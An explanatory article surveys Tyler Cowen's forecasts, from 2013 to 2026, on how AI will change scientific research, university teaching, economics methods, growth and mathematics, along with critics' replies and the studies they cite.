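# Tyler Cowen on how AI will change science, universities and peer review

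## 2013 to early 2025: machines as researchers, assistants and readers

Tyler Cowen is an American economist who has forecast since 2013 that machines will become researchers. In 2026 he extended the forecast to the methods of economics, research papers and academic journals. He trained at Harvard, holds a chair at George Mason University in Virginia, and is chairman and faculty director of its Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. The Society of Professional Economists' *Interview with Tyler Cowen* lists his columns for the New York Times, Bloomberg and now The Free Press. He is better known for Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with his colleague Alex Tabarrok, and for the podcast *Conversations with Tyler*. Most of what he has said about AI and science appeared on the blog, on the podcast or in books for general readers, not in academic journals.

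### How an economics paper reaches a journal

An empirical economics paper starts from a question and a data set. The author chooses which variables to use, which people or years to include and which statistical method to apply. Economists call each combination of these choices a specification. Another specification might give a different answer, so the author reruns the analysis under other specifications and reports these robustness checks next to the main result. The draft then circulates as a working paper, often for a year or more, while the author presents it at seminars and revises it.

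An economist may submit a paper to only one journal at a time. The editor rejects many submissions outright and sends the rest out for peer review, in which referees, usually two to four researchers in the same field, report on whether the result is correct and important. The reports take months. If they are favourable enough, the editor invites a revision, which often goes back to the same referees. Several years can pass between first draft and publication. Leading journals also require a replication package, which contains the data and code others need to reproduce the results.

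Careers depend on acceptance by selective journals, which hiring and tenure committees treat as evidence of quality because they cannot easily judge specialised work themselves (tenure is a permanent post). The five journals that count most in economics are the American Economic Review, Econometrica, the Journal of Political Economy, the Quarterly Journal of Economics and the Review of Economic Studies. Cowen has published in the American Economic Review, but once he had tenure he put much of his effort into blogging, podcasting and building institutions, according to The Past Speaks' blog post *LLMs are Why Everyone Is Arguing About Tyler Cowen Right Now* (2026), which also suggests that journal articles have very few readers.

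### "The End of Average Science"

Cowen's first long treatment of machine research is chapter 11 of *Average Is Over* (2013), a book mostly about jobs and wages. He argues in the book that people whose skills complement intelligent machines will do very well, while pay will stagnate or fall for much of the rest of the population. Cowen, a gifted chess player in his youth, took his model from freestyle chess, in which teams combine people and programs. New Savanna's *Into the Future* (2019), a long commentary by the blogger Bill Benzon, reproduces his main example. Two men from New Hampshire, whose ratings would not have stood out at a good local club, won a freestyle tournament. In the final they beat a grandmaster and his highly rated colleague, who also had programs. The amateurs were better at combining the advice of several programs.

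Cowen did not expect that human advantage to last. The Daily Beast's *Welcome to Tyler Cowen's Future of Genius Machines*, a 2013 review, quotes the sequence he expected in one occupation after another. At first the program adds hardly anything. Then experts in the field work with it and fill its gaps. Later, people who know the program well need to know only a little about the field. Eventually the program is so strong that people have little left to do.

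Chapter 11 applies this to science, which Cowen thought would become harder to understand for three reasons, reproduced in Mind in Mind's *Will we understand science in the future?* (2013). In some fields, problems are becoming more complex and less open to a simple, intuitive breakthrough. Each scientist's contribution keeps getting narrower, as it has for centuries. The third reason is a bold extrapolation: "One day soon, intelligent machines will become formidable researchers in their own right." For the first two, Cowen could point to mathematical proofs that take other mathematicians years to verify, and to the rising average age of Nobel Prize winners, which Krugell's *Average is over* (2014) mentions in summarising the chapter.

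In 2013, by Cowen's account, a scientist typically directed a computer that helped with the scientist's own research. He expected people to move to feeding a computer that does its own research, and then to interpreting what the computer had found. The human would become "the handmaiden rather than the driver of progress". He imagined a machine that produces a new theory of cosmology, perhaps with dimensions nobody can visualise. The theory would make good predictions, but even the best scientists would only partly understand it. A second machine could check the predictions of the first.

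Benzon objected that a cosmologist who cannot follow either machine has no way to tell valid work from nonsense. He also found no argument in the book that machines will propose theories as well as people do, beyond the observation that computers keep improving. In June 2014, a hostile reviewer for the Future of Freedom Foundation asked why an unintelligible theory counts as a theory. Benzon's concern about validity seems weaker for cosmology than for most subjects, since astronomers can check a prediction against telescope observations even if they don't understand how it was derived. It is more serious in economics, where predictions can rarely be tested cleanly and readers have to judge the reasoning.

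Cowen wrote that economics was already shifting from theory to data, and that an important paper in 2013 most likely rested on a clever new data set. He expected the social sciences to merge into one empirical discipline whose members would learn statistical techniques, add some simple theory and spend their time finding or creating data. Programs would search records such as social media profiles and loyalty card data for patterns too complex for a researcher to find.

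Cowen predicted that economists who prefer intuition to data work would have to change roles and become "clearinghouses for and evaluators of the work of others", translating research for the public and for fellow economists. Wai (2014) quotes the passage in *The Skills Needed To Survive The Next Century*. Cowen called these economists freestyle researchers and thought that, "at least for a while", nobody else would have a clear notion of what was going on. Wai remarks that this sounds a lot like Cowen himself.

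Cowen also saw political risks. He expected the science that people could still follow to be practical, predict well and improve lives, but explain less about the world. He feared that educated people outside science, unable to understand it, "might detach from a long-term loyalty to scientific reasoning". He added that science beyond human understanding would be harder to regulate. The Future of Freedom Foundation's reviewer thought the concern about loyalty was probably needless. Cowen's case for it was speculative, though narrow specialisation alone could put some of the same distance between these people and science.

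### ChatGPT and the research assistant

The machines in *Average Is Over* were mostly specialists, such as chess engines. Cowen did write that computers were on the verge of understanding all of human language, but his example was Siri, the iPhone's assistant. In a 2019 essay, Benzon judged that claim about language badly wrong. When he reposted the essay in September 2022, he added that GPT-3, an early large language model, had not changed his mind. Large language models are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text that can write and reason in response to instructions. Less than three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone ask such a model about any subject in ordinary words and get a usable answer.

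In Every's *Economist Tyler Cowen Thinks ChatGPT Will Change Your Job* (2024), an edited interview, Cowen said he had always assumed that intelligent machines would be autonomous reasoning tools. He had not expected them to be so good with words and emotions.

He discussed what this meant for economists in a June 2023 lecture at the London School of Economics, part of a programme named after Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people and that no planner can collect it. In its announcement, *Economics, Hayek, and Large Language Models* (2023), LSE asked whether words describe economies better than economists had thought, and whether knowledge that people cannot articulate now matters more or less. According to short notes published by an audience member, *Tyler Cowen: Hayek lecture*, Cowen said that everyone now has "a research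 assistant, colleague and architect", though not a carpenter or gardener. The notes also report his view that memorised facts and routine office work lose value, while personal networks, charisma and the ability to manage an assistant gain it. He thought central planning becomes harder, because people with such help start more projects and the economy grows more complex.

For researchers, this makes carrying out a task a less scarce skill than choosing it, giving the assistant enough context and judging the result. In the interview with Every, Cowen guessed that AI would at first narrow the gaps between people's abilities, since it helps weak writers more than strong ones. In the long run, he expected the largest gains to go to people who have many ideas and can start projects.

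Cowen's evidence that skilled workers already relied on such assistants came from Italy. A GPT-4 summary of the lecture, which the audience member made from a poor automatic transcript, includes a claim that a temporary ban on ChatGPT cut programming output in Italy by 50% overnight. The figure matches *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block in late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky, economists at Monash University, studied the public activity of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian users' activity after the ban with the change among users in Austria and France over the same days (difference-in-differences).

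The 50% drop applies only to software releases by users who listed a company or other organisation, and only to the first two business days of the ban. On an average day, about 2.4% of these users published a release, meaning a finished version of a program for others to install. The ban lowered that chance by about 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity and broader measures of their coding did not fall measurably, and users without an affiliation showed no effect. By the third business day, the gap in releases was no longer statistically significant. Searches for virtual private networks and use of the anonymity software Tor rose in Italy, and Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had probably lost the time getting around the block. If they are right, the drop reflects the disruption caused by the ban more than the assistant's effect on productivity.

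A year later the two economists replaced the study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky 2024), which covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and gave a different result. Experienced developers' overall output showed no systematic change, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers produced more without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to record any output in the two business days after the ban, and the quality of their work rose too. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of 2023 often gave wrong answers about code and that beginners were slow to notice. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout, so neither study measures the effect of losing AI altogether. Cowen cited the best figure available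 in June 2023, but the larger study did not confirm it, and the newer result runs against his guess that weaker workers gain first. That result is little evidence about later, more accurate models.

### GOAT and Cowen's own use of AI

Later in 2023 Cowen published *GOAT: Who is the Greatest Economist of all Time and Why Does it Matter?*, a comparison of economists such as Adam Smith, John Stuart Mill, Keynes and Hayek. He put it online for free with a chatbot, so that readers could ask questions about the text or request a summary instead of reading it from beginning to end.

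Cowen consults other people's writing in the same way. He told Every that he uses ChatGPT to learn obscure pockets of history, where he finds it more intelligent than in many other areas. For his podcast, he interviewed a GPT version of the eighteenth-century writer Jonathan Swift for an hour, on the first try, and by his account it made no mistakes. He makes his prompts specific. He said a plain question about inflation gets an answer little better than Wikipedia's, but asking how Milton Friedman would answer it points the model towards "smarter bits". He also asks for comparisons, even when he doesn't need them, because they tend to bring out the best material. To prepare a podcast on insurance with Tabarrok, he asked why anyone would buy life insurance that doubles as a savings plan and found the reply average. He then asked for a critique in the voice of a sophisticated investment adviser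 and graded that reply an A.

In most of these uses, an error does little harm. Cowen said he wanted context from the insurance answers and did not need exact facts. He also expected that if he asked for the three best books on Swift, one would not exist. When he wanted to know the rate of inflation under a Byzantine emperor, ChatGPT gave no clear answer, but Perplexity, a search tool that attaches sources, did. "Google is for links, AI is for learning, Perplexity is for references," he says in Every's *Economist Tyler Cowen on How ChatGPT Is Changing Your Job*, a summary of the same conversation. That standard of accuracy would be too low for a referee checking a paper, and at this stage Cowen was not proposing that referees adopt it.

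### Writing for the AIs

In a January 2025 Bloomberg column, Cowen wrote that he had begun to think of AI systems as part of his audience, and he advised anyone who writes to do the same. The column appeared on 17 January as *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*, and a newspaper reprinted it ten days later as *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*.

His main reason was influence. He already used language models at least ten times as much as Google and expected many others to follow, so a writer who shifts a model's answers even slightly reaches everyone who asks it. He also conjectured that models might favour writers who take them seriously, just as scholars tend to cite people who cite them. Finally, he suggested that writers could gain a kind of immortality. People forget nearly all authors, even famous ones, but a writer's great-grandchildren could ask a model that has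 learned from the writer's work what he or she thought.

An author who accepts this would make their work free to read, since paywalled text is less likely to reach a model. They would also cover many subjects and record their feelings and dislikes as well as their conclusions. Cowen thought podcasts help because they preserve a person's voice and way of reacting to people. Chatbots could already imitate him fairly well by then. During the Every interview, the host built one to answer as Cowen would, and Cowen judged two of its three answers excellent and the third fine but with "no Tyler in it".

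The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, and his strongest objection is about persuasion. He expects AI companies to use later training to make their models neutral on contested matters such as religion, whatever text the models have absorbed. Even without this, a model that averaged everything ever written on a question would give one essay almost no weight, and a model able to think the question through would soon go beyond the essay. Cowen's advice needs a model between these two, one that a good argument can still persuade, and Alexander saw no theory of AI motivation that predicts one.

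He was more positive about supplying information. ChatGPT sometimes referred him to his own posts, and he considered that good work, but he thought its value would be temporary because he expected models to review the evidence on a topic equally well themselves in a few years. That seems right for surveys of published research. It applies less to an author who reports something that no other text contains, such as a new data set or first-hand experience.

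### The 2013 forecast in early 2025

By early 2025 Cowen had been right about language and about the value of working well with machines. Science as a whole had not reached the stage at which people mainly interpret a computer's research, though there were partial examples. *Meet Adam, the "Scientist" Who Never Sleeps* (Wang and Barabási, 2020) describes a robot that formed and tested its own hypotheses, but Adam worked on a narrow set of questions about yeast and predates Cowen's book. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It comes close to his picture of accurate prediction without an explanation that people can follow. But people had still chosen the problem and designed the system, and no machine had produced a theory of cosmology. His fear for public loyalty to science therefore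 remained untested as far as machines were concerned.

Cowen's forecast about economists was going wrong. He had expected machines to take over running studies from start to finish, while people would keep the work of finding, summarising and translating other people's research, "at least for a while". That qualifier allowed for machines to do the second kind of work eventually, but language models took it up early. Running a whole study was still mostly a human job.

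On 3 February 2025, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen argued that inefficient and government-subsidised sectors, which make up a large part of the economy, would be slow to adopt AI or to use it well. Most universities belong to such a sector.

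## From 2025: pressure on universities and the speed of science

In an interview recorded at a 2024 conference and released in January 2025, Cowen told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to sit with a committee at a mid-tier state university that was planning how to use AI in its curriculum. He predicted that the committee would write a report that sounded like GPT-4. In a talk that the Iowa State Daily covered, he ranked higher education last in how quickly it adapts to AI.

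On 8 January 2026 Cowen presented a proposal for doing better in a lecture at the University of Austin, a small private university in Texas. The university's recording is titled *Tyler Cowen is bullish on AI education* (2026). In February he defended the proposal on EconTalk (2026), the podcast of Russ Roberts, an economist and the president of Shalem College in Jerusalem.

### Lectures, homework and grades

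Cowen (2023) had already written in a newspaper column that a professor who can recite a lot of information is less impressive once AI delivers it more cheaply. He expected inspiration, charisma and mentoring to matter more. He still lectures because he finds face-to-face communication more vivid. In February 2026, he asked his class on the history of economic thought to use AI to learn a model by the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo. He planned to teach the next model himself and wanted the students to compare the two teachers in their own minds.

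In *Everyone's Using AI to Cheat at School. That's a Good Thing*, Cowen (2025) advised teachers to assume that every student has an invisible, very high-quality helper with homework. He proposed requiring students to use AI for much of their written work, with the professor grading the joint product to a higher standard. Students would write the rest alone, since Cowen regards writing as the best training in thinking. To enforce this, a college would lock students in a room without AI for 2 or 3% of their output and compare the results with what they hand in. A large gap would lead to a conversation and perhaps more supervised essays, not expulsion. The check requires little supervision, but if a student writes a hundred pieces, two or three supervised ones will reveal only big differences, and some of those will come from nerves, as Cowen acknowledged.

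Cowen would give a third of all course time to learning to work with AI. This need not push out other subjects, because students can learn to use AI while reading Homer's *Odyssey*, and a biology class can learn to fit AI into a laboratory. The economist Arnold Kling, whose essay makes up much of the Marginal Revolution post *Tyler Cowen’s AI campus* (2026), explains that the share is high because this is a period of transition, in which AI's abilities are changing too fast for good practice to settle.

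Cowen also proposed letting AI teach whole courses. His example was a course on Tudor England, which the University of Austin did not offer. A human coach, who need not know the period, would help the student prompt an AI for a reading list and quizzes, and the AI would grade the quizzes and papers. A person could certify the final grade if that reassures people. He prefers a version in which the student only talks with an AI for about three months and a second AI grades the transcript. He asked colleges to start with one such course per student, perhaps only once in four years, which would be 2.5% of a forty-course degree.

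### Roberts's objections

Roberts doubted that learning to use AI needs a third of the curriculum, since people will work out most of the tricks within a year or two. Cowen agreed that prompting will become trivial but said that asking good questions is an unending task. A newcomer to the *Odyssey*, for example, doesn't know to ask whether people composed it orally, or what the society in it used for money.

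Roberts's deeper worry was about what a conversation with a machine leaves out. First-year students at Shalem read Plato, Aristotle and Homer together in groups of 25 or fewer. Some have come back from war and read the *Iliad*, a poem about wrath and bloodshed, alongside others who have fought. He said people come to Shalem more to become something than to study something, and he doubted that a student could keep up a conversation with AI for a whole term. Cowen answered that a college can require groups where the subject needs them, and that the 15-week term is artificial. He also cited Adam Smith, who wanted professors to compete for students, and said students would stop taking an AI course if it lacked warmth or depth.

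That reply assumes students can tell when they are learning, and there is some evidence that they can't. One Useful Thing's *Post-apocalyptic education*, by a professor who writes about AI in teaching, describes an experiment at a high school in Turkey. Some students used GPT-4 for homework through the ordinary ChatGPT interface, and others used a version instructed to act as a tutor. Homework scores rose sharply, but the ordinary interface undermined learning. Cowen told Roberts that few of the special tutoring products will succeed and that people will simply use the basic model, which was the harmful choice in this experiment. The models are much better now, though a better model also makes it easier to skip the work. Enrolment alone would therefore be a poor test of his proposal, and a college that tried it would need a final examination without AI. His case is stronger for small colleges,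 where he pointed out that the alternative to an AI course is often no course at all.

Neither man expects colleges to disappear. Cowen expects them to keep in-person teaching, mentoring and practice in thinking, but to lose their hold on certification. He thinks an AI that examined someone for a day could report on their knowledge, strengths and temperament far better than a list of grades. He expects colleges to change slowly because they sell teaching and certification together and don't want to separate them, and because most professors don't know how to teach with AI and administrators know even less. In Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, a 2026 podcast interview, he added that new institutions may have to displace the old ones, which can take a generation.

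### Junior tasks and the training of researchers

Universities also train researchers, and much of that training happens outside courses. The economist Jacob Light discusses his study of higher education's exposure to AI in Education Next's *Higher Ed Has Withstood Past Innovative Shocks. AI Is Hitting Different*. He finds that fields that depend on data analysis are especially exposed. Economics is one of them, and beginners in economics learn to do research as assistants who clean data, write code and run the first estimates.

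In *AI Can Produce Research. Who Will Produce Researchers?* (2026), Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, describes how he used AI agents to finish a hundred-page study of rural broadband subsidies in two weeks for a few hundred dollars. He estimates that it would once have taken him a year and several human assistants, who would have learned from their mistakes. Directing the agents well takes the kind of experience he gained as a beginner. No single researcher has much reason to pay for this training if agents are cheaper, even though all researchers will later need people who have had it. Wallsten also thinks AI could improve the training, so its loss is not inevitable.

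In November he looked for signs of it in print. *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten 2026) used language models to read the acknowledgments of all 11,718 working papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American outlet for new economics papers, issued from 2018 through October 2026. Before ChatGPT's release, 40% of papers thanked a research assistant, compared with 37% afterwards. The share of papers disclosing AI use rose from zero to about 5%.

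The size of the decline depends on the comparison. Credits to assistants were unusually common in 2021 and 2022, perhaps because of the pandemic. Compared with 2018 and 2019 alone, the fall is only two to two and a half points, which is borderline statistically significant. Among authors who published with the NBER in both periods, it is three to five points. Credits in asset pricing, a branch of finance, fell by ten points in 2025 and 2026, yet none of the field's 2026 papers stood out for disclosing AI use. The most striking case is a small series on statistical methods, where 2 of 28 papers thanked an assistant in 2026 and 8 disclosed AI use. But Wallsten noticed that series only after looking through every programme, and its authors still thanked assistants on 39% of their other papers that year.

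Acknowledgments are weak evidence because they reflect customs about whom to thank as well as whom the authors hired. An author who used an assistant for ten hours instead of five hundred may write the same acknowledgment, and authors don't have to mention AI. Papers also appear long after the work behind them, and AI agents that could do multi-step empirical tasks with little supervision arrived only in 2025. The figures are therefore evidence against a sudden replacement of assistants up to about 2025, but they are little help in judging 2026. Wallsten's own method is better evidence about the present, since Claude carried out the study under his direction and ChatGPT ran an independent replication.

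### Half a percentage point a year

Even if AI can do a year of an economist's work in two weeks, Cowen doesn't think science as a whole will speed up by a similar factor. He told Patel that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual economic growth, a figure he has called "very much a guess".

Cowen starts from the fact that research and production need several inputs at once. When one of them, intelligence, becomes cheap, the others limit the result more, and each further unit of intelligence is worth less. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials and regulators. New machines need energy, and power stations take years to build. People resist changes to their jobs and habits, and Cowen expects more opposition as the effects become visible. When asked to name the bottlenecks, he pointed at the audience and said "Humans." He noted that much of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks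 reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce.

Cowen roughly estimates that the sectors he expects to be slow to use AI (government, health care, education and nonprofits) make up half of the American economy. As other sectors become more productive, wages rise everywhere, so the slow sectors become relatively more expensive and take up a larger share of spending. Economists call this cost disease, and it lowers average productivity growth.

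Suppose a project takes ten years, with two spent on analysis and eight on experiments, approvals and waiting. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the two years become 0.2 and the project takes 8.2 years. Even with instant analysis, it would take eight. In general, if work that takes up a share *s* of the time becomes *k* times faster, the project takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* of its original time. Cowen's example of a drug that arrives in 10 years instead of 20 needs a bigger change, since at least half of the 20 years would have to be work that AI can shorten.

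The example leaves out two ways AI can speed up science. AI can start many more projects at once, and by choosing better candidates it can avoid trials of drugs that would have failed. Cowen accepts the first point and expects millions of new jobs for people who run experiments on AI's ideas. Hiring them would increase the number of experiments that can be run at once.

The argument is convincing against growth of 20 or 30% a year, but it doesn't establish Cowen's estimate that AI will add half a percentage point. If half the economy gained nothing, one extra point of growth in the other half would produce his figure, but five extra points would raise overall growth by two and a half. His estimate has a precedent in the late 1990s, when better software and inventory management raised American productivity growth by about half a point. He agrees that AI is far better than that software, but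 says that adoption, not quality, limits its effect.

Patel also cited China, which grew by about 10% a year for decades. Cowen answered that China started from about $200 a head, and that growth during the Industrial Revolution was typically about 1.5%. Patel then cited a model by the growth economist Chad Jones in which more people produce more ideas, so billions of artificial researchers should have an enormous effect. Cowen thinks the model depends too much on one factor. He trusts AI researchers on what AI models will be able to do, and scholars of past technologies on how fast people will adopt them.

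Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks that automated AI research could set off explosive growth. Unlike studies of drugs or broadband, AI research improves the researcher. If one generation of AI took a year to design the next, and each new generation did the job in half the time of the last, the steps would take 12 months, then 6, then 3, and an unlimited number of them would fit into two years. But if four of the first 12 months went on building and running computers, and nothing could shorten those four, the steps would shrink towards four months and progress would level off at three times its original speed. Ideas may also get harder to find with each step, which could stop the acceleration sooner. Cowen and Korinek can therefore agree that AI will do research and still disagree about growth, if they differ on how much of the process better AI can speed up.

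Guesses about the outcome vary widely. In *The Great Inflection?*, an earlier debate in Asterisk, one side put the chance of explosive growth at 65% once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, and the other put it at 10 to 20%. Ten years of 20% growth would produce about as much progress as 90 years at the twentieth-century rate of 2%.

### Mathematics without laboratories

Mathematics is a good test of both views because mathematicians need no trials, permits or laboratories. In May 2025 Cowen wrote that language models were "not yet geared up to do mathematics". By September 2026 they were solving some of the field's most famous problems. On 7 September the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a result on the Euler equations, which describe the flow of an ideal fluid. The next day OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns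 fluids with friction and carries one of the million-dollar Millennium prizes. Buckmaster (2026), in *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, compares the moment to the chess champion Garry Kasparov's matches against the computer Deep Blue. Cowen had used the same comparison with Patel when discussing his own list of hard economics questions. He said he felt he was still in the first match, which Kasparov won.

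Korinek's argument depends on progress this fast, and Cowen allowed for it. In the Sana interview he called sciences that need no experiments "pretty uncapped" and expected AI to solve many of the Millennium problems, if they have solutions. But he doubted that this would raise living standards much until someone turned the results into products, a step that testing, law and the need for public trust would slow again. The proofs confirm his forecast about these sciences but can't yet confirm the one about living standards. They also don't show that AI research can keep speeding itself up, since building better AI takes chips and electricity as well as proofs.

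AI has made proofs in mathematics plentiful, and human understanding is now scarce by comparison. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, writes that solving problems was always a proxy for the real goal, human understanding, and that the proxy loses value when machines produce proofs without that understanding. Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics videos of 3Blue1Brown, wants universities to give academic credit for "motivated explanations". Before the September results, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, had already urged the field to examine its goals and values in a talk at the July congress of mathematicians, presented in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, criticises an "excessive emphasis" on automated problem solving and describes a future in which AI helps to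 sustain the mathematical community and its understanding. In November he called the future "quite bright", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* (2026).

Tao and many other prominent mathematicians also signed a public statement in September arguing that the people who control AI will largely determine whether it helps or harms the field. Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, found no argument for that claim. He thinks the outcome depends mainly on how well mathematicians adapt. In his view, they can give status, pay and promotions to people who fill gaps in understanding after an AI has proved a theorem, and AI may help to teach that understanding too. He expects interest in mathematics and its funding to rise, at least in the medium term. He also wrote that mathematicians will have to get used to being "subordinates or handmaidens of the AIs",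 much as he predicted for scientists in 2013. He expects AI to surpass him as a columnist, too.

Cowen and Sanderson want much the same reward system, and the proposal seems right, but it is harder to carry out than Cowen suggests. Committees rewarded proofs partly because a proof is either correct or not, whereas they would have to argue about the quality of an explanation. The committees also belong to universities, which Cowen considers the slowest institutions to adapt. Buckmaster is concerned about graduate students and postdocs, who can't wait because they need recognition for their ideas before they have permanent posts.

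### Growth so far

In the Sana interview, Joel Hellermark, the company's founder, said AI was "not really showing up much in the macro data". That is compatible with Cowen's forecast but hardly confirms it, because productivity growth often moves by half a point for other reasons. Cowen says the gains are hard to see because an employee who uses AI to write a memo in ten minutes that would have taken four hours often keeps the time saved as leisure and doesn't tell the boss.

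His long-run claim is harder to reconcile with his estimate of an extra half a percentage point of annual growth. He told Hellermark that in 30 years people will feel they have lived in two completely different worlds. An economy that grows by 2.5% a year is only about 16% larger after 30 years than one that grows by 2%. Cowen replies that growth statistics miss new things. If medicine learned to cure pancreatic cancer, the price of a cure would fall from infinity to some finite sum, and no index handles that well. He may be right, but then his forecast of a transformed world does not depend on the half point.

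In that interview he kept the estimate. He said he would revise it immediately if inefficient institutions rushed to adopt AI and worked as hard as they could to build it in, but he considered that highly unlikely. In his September post on the mathematicians, he predicted "enormous" benefits for economic science but gave no new figure for growth.

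## March to October 2026: new research methods and the end of the paper

Cowen's earlier forecasts were mainly about who would do research. In March 2026 he turned to research methods, starting with marginalism, the central idea of modern economics. Marginalism explains choices by the value and cost of one more unit. For example, water costs less than diamonds, even though people need it to live, because most people have plenty of water and another glass is worth little to them. William Stanley Jevons, Léon Walras and Carl Menger published versions of the idea in the early 1870s, and the theory of supply and demand relies on it.

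*The Marginal Revolution* (Cowen, 2026) spends three chapters on the slow rise of the idea in its title and a fourth on that idea's decline. The work is free online and shares its name with Cowen's blog. When he announced the work, he said it was about 40,000 words long and contained "not a word from the AIs". But he published it with Claude attached, so that readers can discuss the text with it as they read.

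### The argument of chapter 4

Cowen can easily imagine that in less than 20 years economists will regard marginalism as a "historical curiosity", though still a true one. Language models have learned it from their training text and answer questions about it very well, but he expects it to be a very small part of what they contain, and he expects that economists who use them will rarely have to think about it.

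Some of the decline predates AI. The share of theoretical papers in three leading journals fell by 31.6 percentage points between 1963 and 2011. Cowen sometimes asks job candidates, mostly from top graduate programmes, to reason through an economic problem on the spot. Well over half give answers he doesn't consider really good, though they can describe their robustness checks in great detail. This evidence suggests that economists rely less on marginal reasoning than they used to, but it doesn't suggest that AI will replace it. To support that claim, Cowen needs cases in which methods too complex for anyone to hold in mind do better than theory.

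### Asset pricing with 360,000 factors

His strongest case is finance. In the 1960s economists built a model of share prices on the marginalist idea that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. Investors therefore dislike risk and demand higher returns from shares that rise and fall with the whole market. In 1992 Eugene Fama and Kenneth French showed that this sensitivity to the market did not explain average returns. Later models added more factors, which are common influences on returns such as company size, and a standard version has six.

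In *APT or “AIPT”?* (2024), Didisheim, Ke and colleagues went much further and built nonlinear models with many more factors than training observations. These models described returns far better than simpler ones. By Cowen's account, the largest had 360,000 factors and cut pricing errors by 54.8% compared with the six-factor model. He asks what intuitions that many factors could possibly support.

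A model with more factors than observations can fit its training data perfectly, including the noise, so the result matters only because it held on data outside the training sample. Didisheim and colleagues added in a 2025 revision that the complex models are more than twice as sensitive to long-run macroeconomic activity. So economists can still study what such a model responds to even if they can't follow each factor, which leaves more room for economic interpretation than Cowen's question implies.

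More recent work on trading shows how often patterns of this kind disappear. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes trading strategies and fixed code tests them on successive periods of data. The code can open the final period only once. One strategy passed the earlier tests with Sharpe ratios (return relative to risk) near 3, but its ratio fell to 0.26 in the final period. Most of the other ideas also failed, but two results survived.

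Finance also suits Cowen's argument unusually well because an investor who can predict returns has little need to explain them. A government considering a higher minimum wage needs to know what effects the increase would have, and a model that predicts employment well under the present wage may not predict those effects. Cowen expects other fields to change more slowly because they will require more time and investment, but better data alone would not remove the need to understand cause and effect in cases like this.

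### Simulated people and real experiments

Cowen's second case is a method that Benjamin Manning, Kehang Zhu and John Horton (2024) call "fully automated social science". As he describes it, the system sets up a standard economic situation, such as an auction, and generates artificial data by having language models play the seller and the bidders. It fits a causal model to these data and passes the results to another language model, which predicts how the outcome would change if the conditions did. This worked better than asking a language model directly what would happen. Cowen thinks the method could be among the biggest recent advances in economics, though he says its usefulness remains to be seen.

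A simulated auction is direct evidence only about language models. It is evidence about people to the extent that the models behave like them, which researchers have to check against real behaviour. Vivalt (2026) ran a related check in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* Economists often publicly register their plans for an experiment before they have its results. Vivalt gave models the plans from 39 papers whose results came out after the models' training data ended, and asked them to forecast 889 effects. The forecasts were substantially more accurate than a guess of zero or a guess based on the average effect in the other papers.

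The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations. That is small compared with an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, but about half the size of an effect of 0.1. The average error was 0.093, so some forecasts missed by much more. Vivalt's results support the premise that language models hold usable information about human behaviour. Her study doesn't test the auction method, because she asked the models for forecasts directly. For now, the sensible use of such forecasts is to help researchers choose which experiments to run.

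### Hypotheses from photographs

In the third case, a machine helps to find the hypothesis. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, studied how American judges decide which defendants to jail before trial. (Cowen describes the outcome as the sentence, which is a different decision.) Cowen says the data set has 51,751 observations. An algorithm given only the pixels of a defendant's police photograph accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the decisions. This is a smaller share of the total variation, much of which may not be predictable.

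To find out what the algorithm had detected, Ludwig and Mullainathan generated artificial faces and altered them step by step to change the predicted risk of jail. They then asked people to describe the differences, which revealed two features that earlier research had not identified: how well-groomed a defendant looks and how heavy the face is. Both correlated with the judges' real decisions, even after allowing for known demographic and psychological factors.

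Cowen stresses that such an algorithm can have tens of millions of parameters and is far from transparent to researchers or referees. But the procedure produced two hypotheses that anyone can understand and other researchers can test without the algorithm. People also had to put those hypotheses into words. The case is good evidence for a new research method, but weak evidence that human intuition is becoming less important.

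### Three replies

In *AI, Price Theory, and the Future of Economics Research*, the economist Lynne Kiesling (2026) thinks Cowen is wrong "in an instructive way". She treats AI as a change in relative prices. Coding, literature searches and standard estimates become cheap, so judgment about what is worth studying and which results apply elsewhere becomes relatively more valuable. She argues that working out what is still scarce is itself marginal reasoning. She also expects AI to make contracts, archives and meeting transcripts easier to use as evidence, which could revive the study of institutions.

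Cowen grants that economists can describe any choice in marginal terms after the fact, but he still expects marginalist insights, probably of every kind, to move further from the frontier of research. The main disagreement is over whether judgment will stay scarce. Kiesling cites a 2025 paper, *Science in the Age of Algorithms*, in which Mullainathan and Rambachan argue that algorithms can formalise the search for anomalies, the creation of theories and the choice between them. If so, some of the judgment she expects to gain value may also become less scarce. For now, her view has support from Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who was Barack Obama's top White House economist. Irwin (2026) reports in *AI economic research is getting really good* that Furman finds AI better at replacing routine analysis than at generating groundbreaking ideas. Irwin adds that what counts as routine changes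 with each new model.
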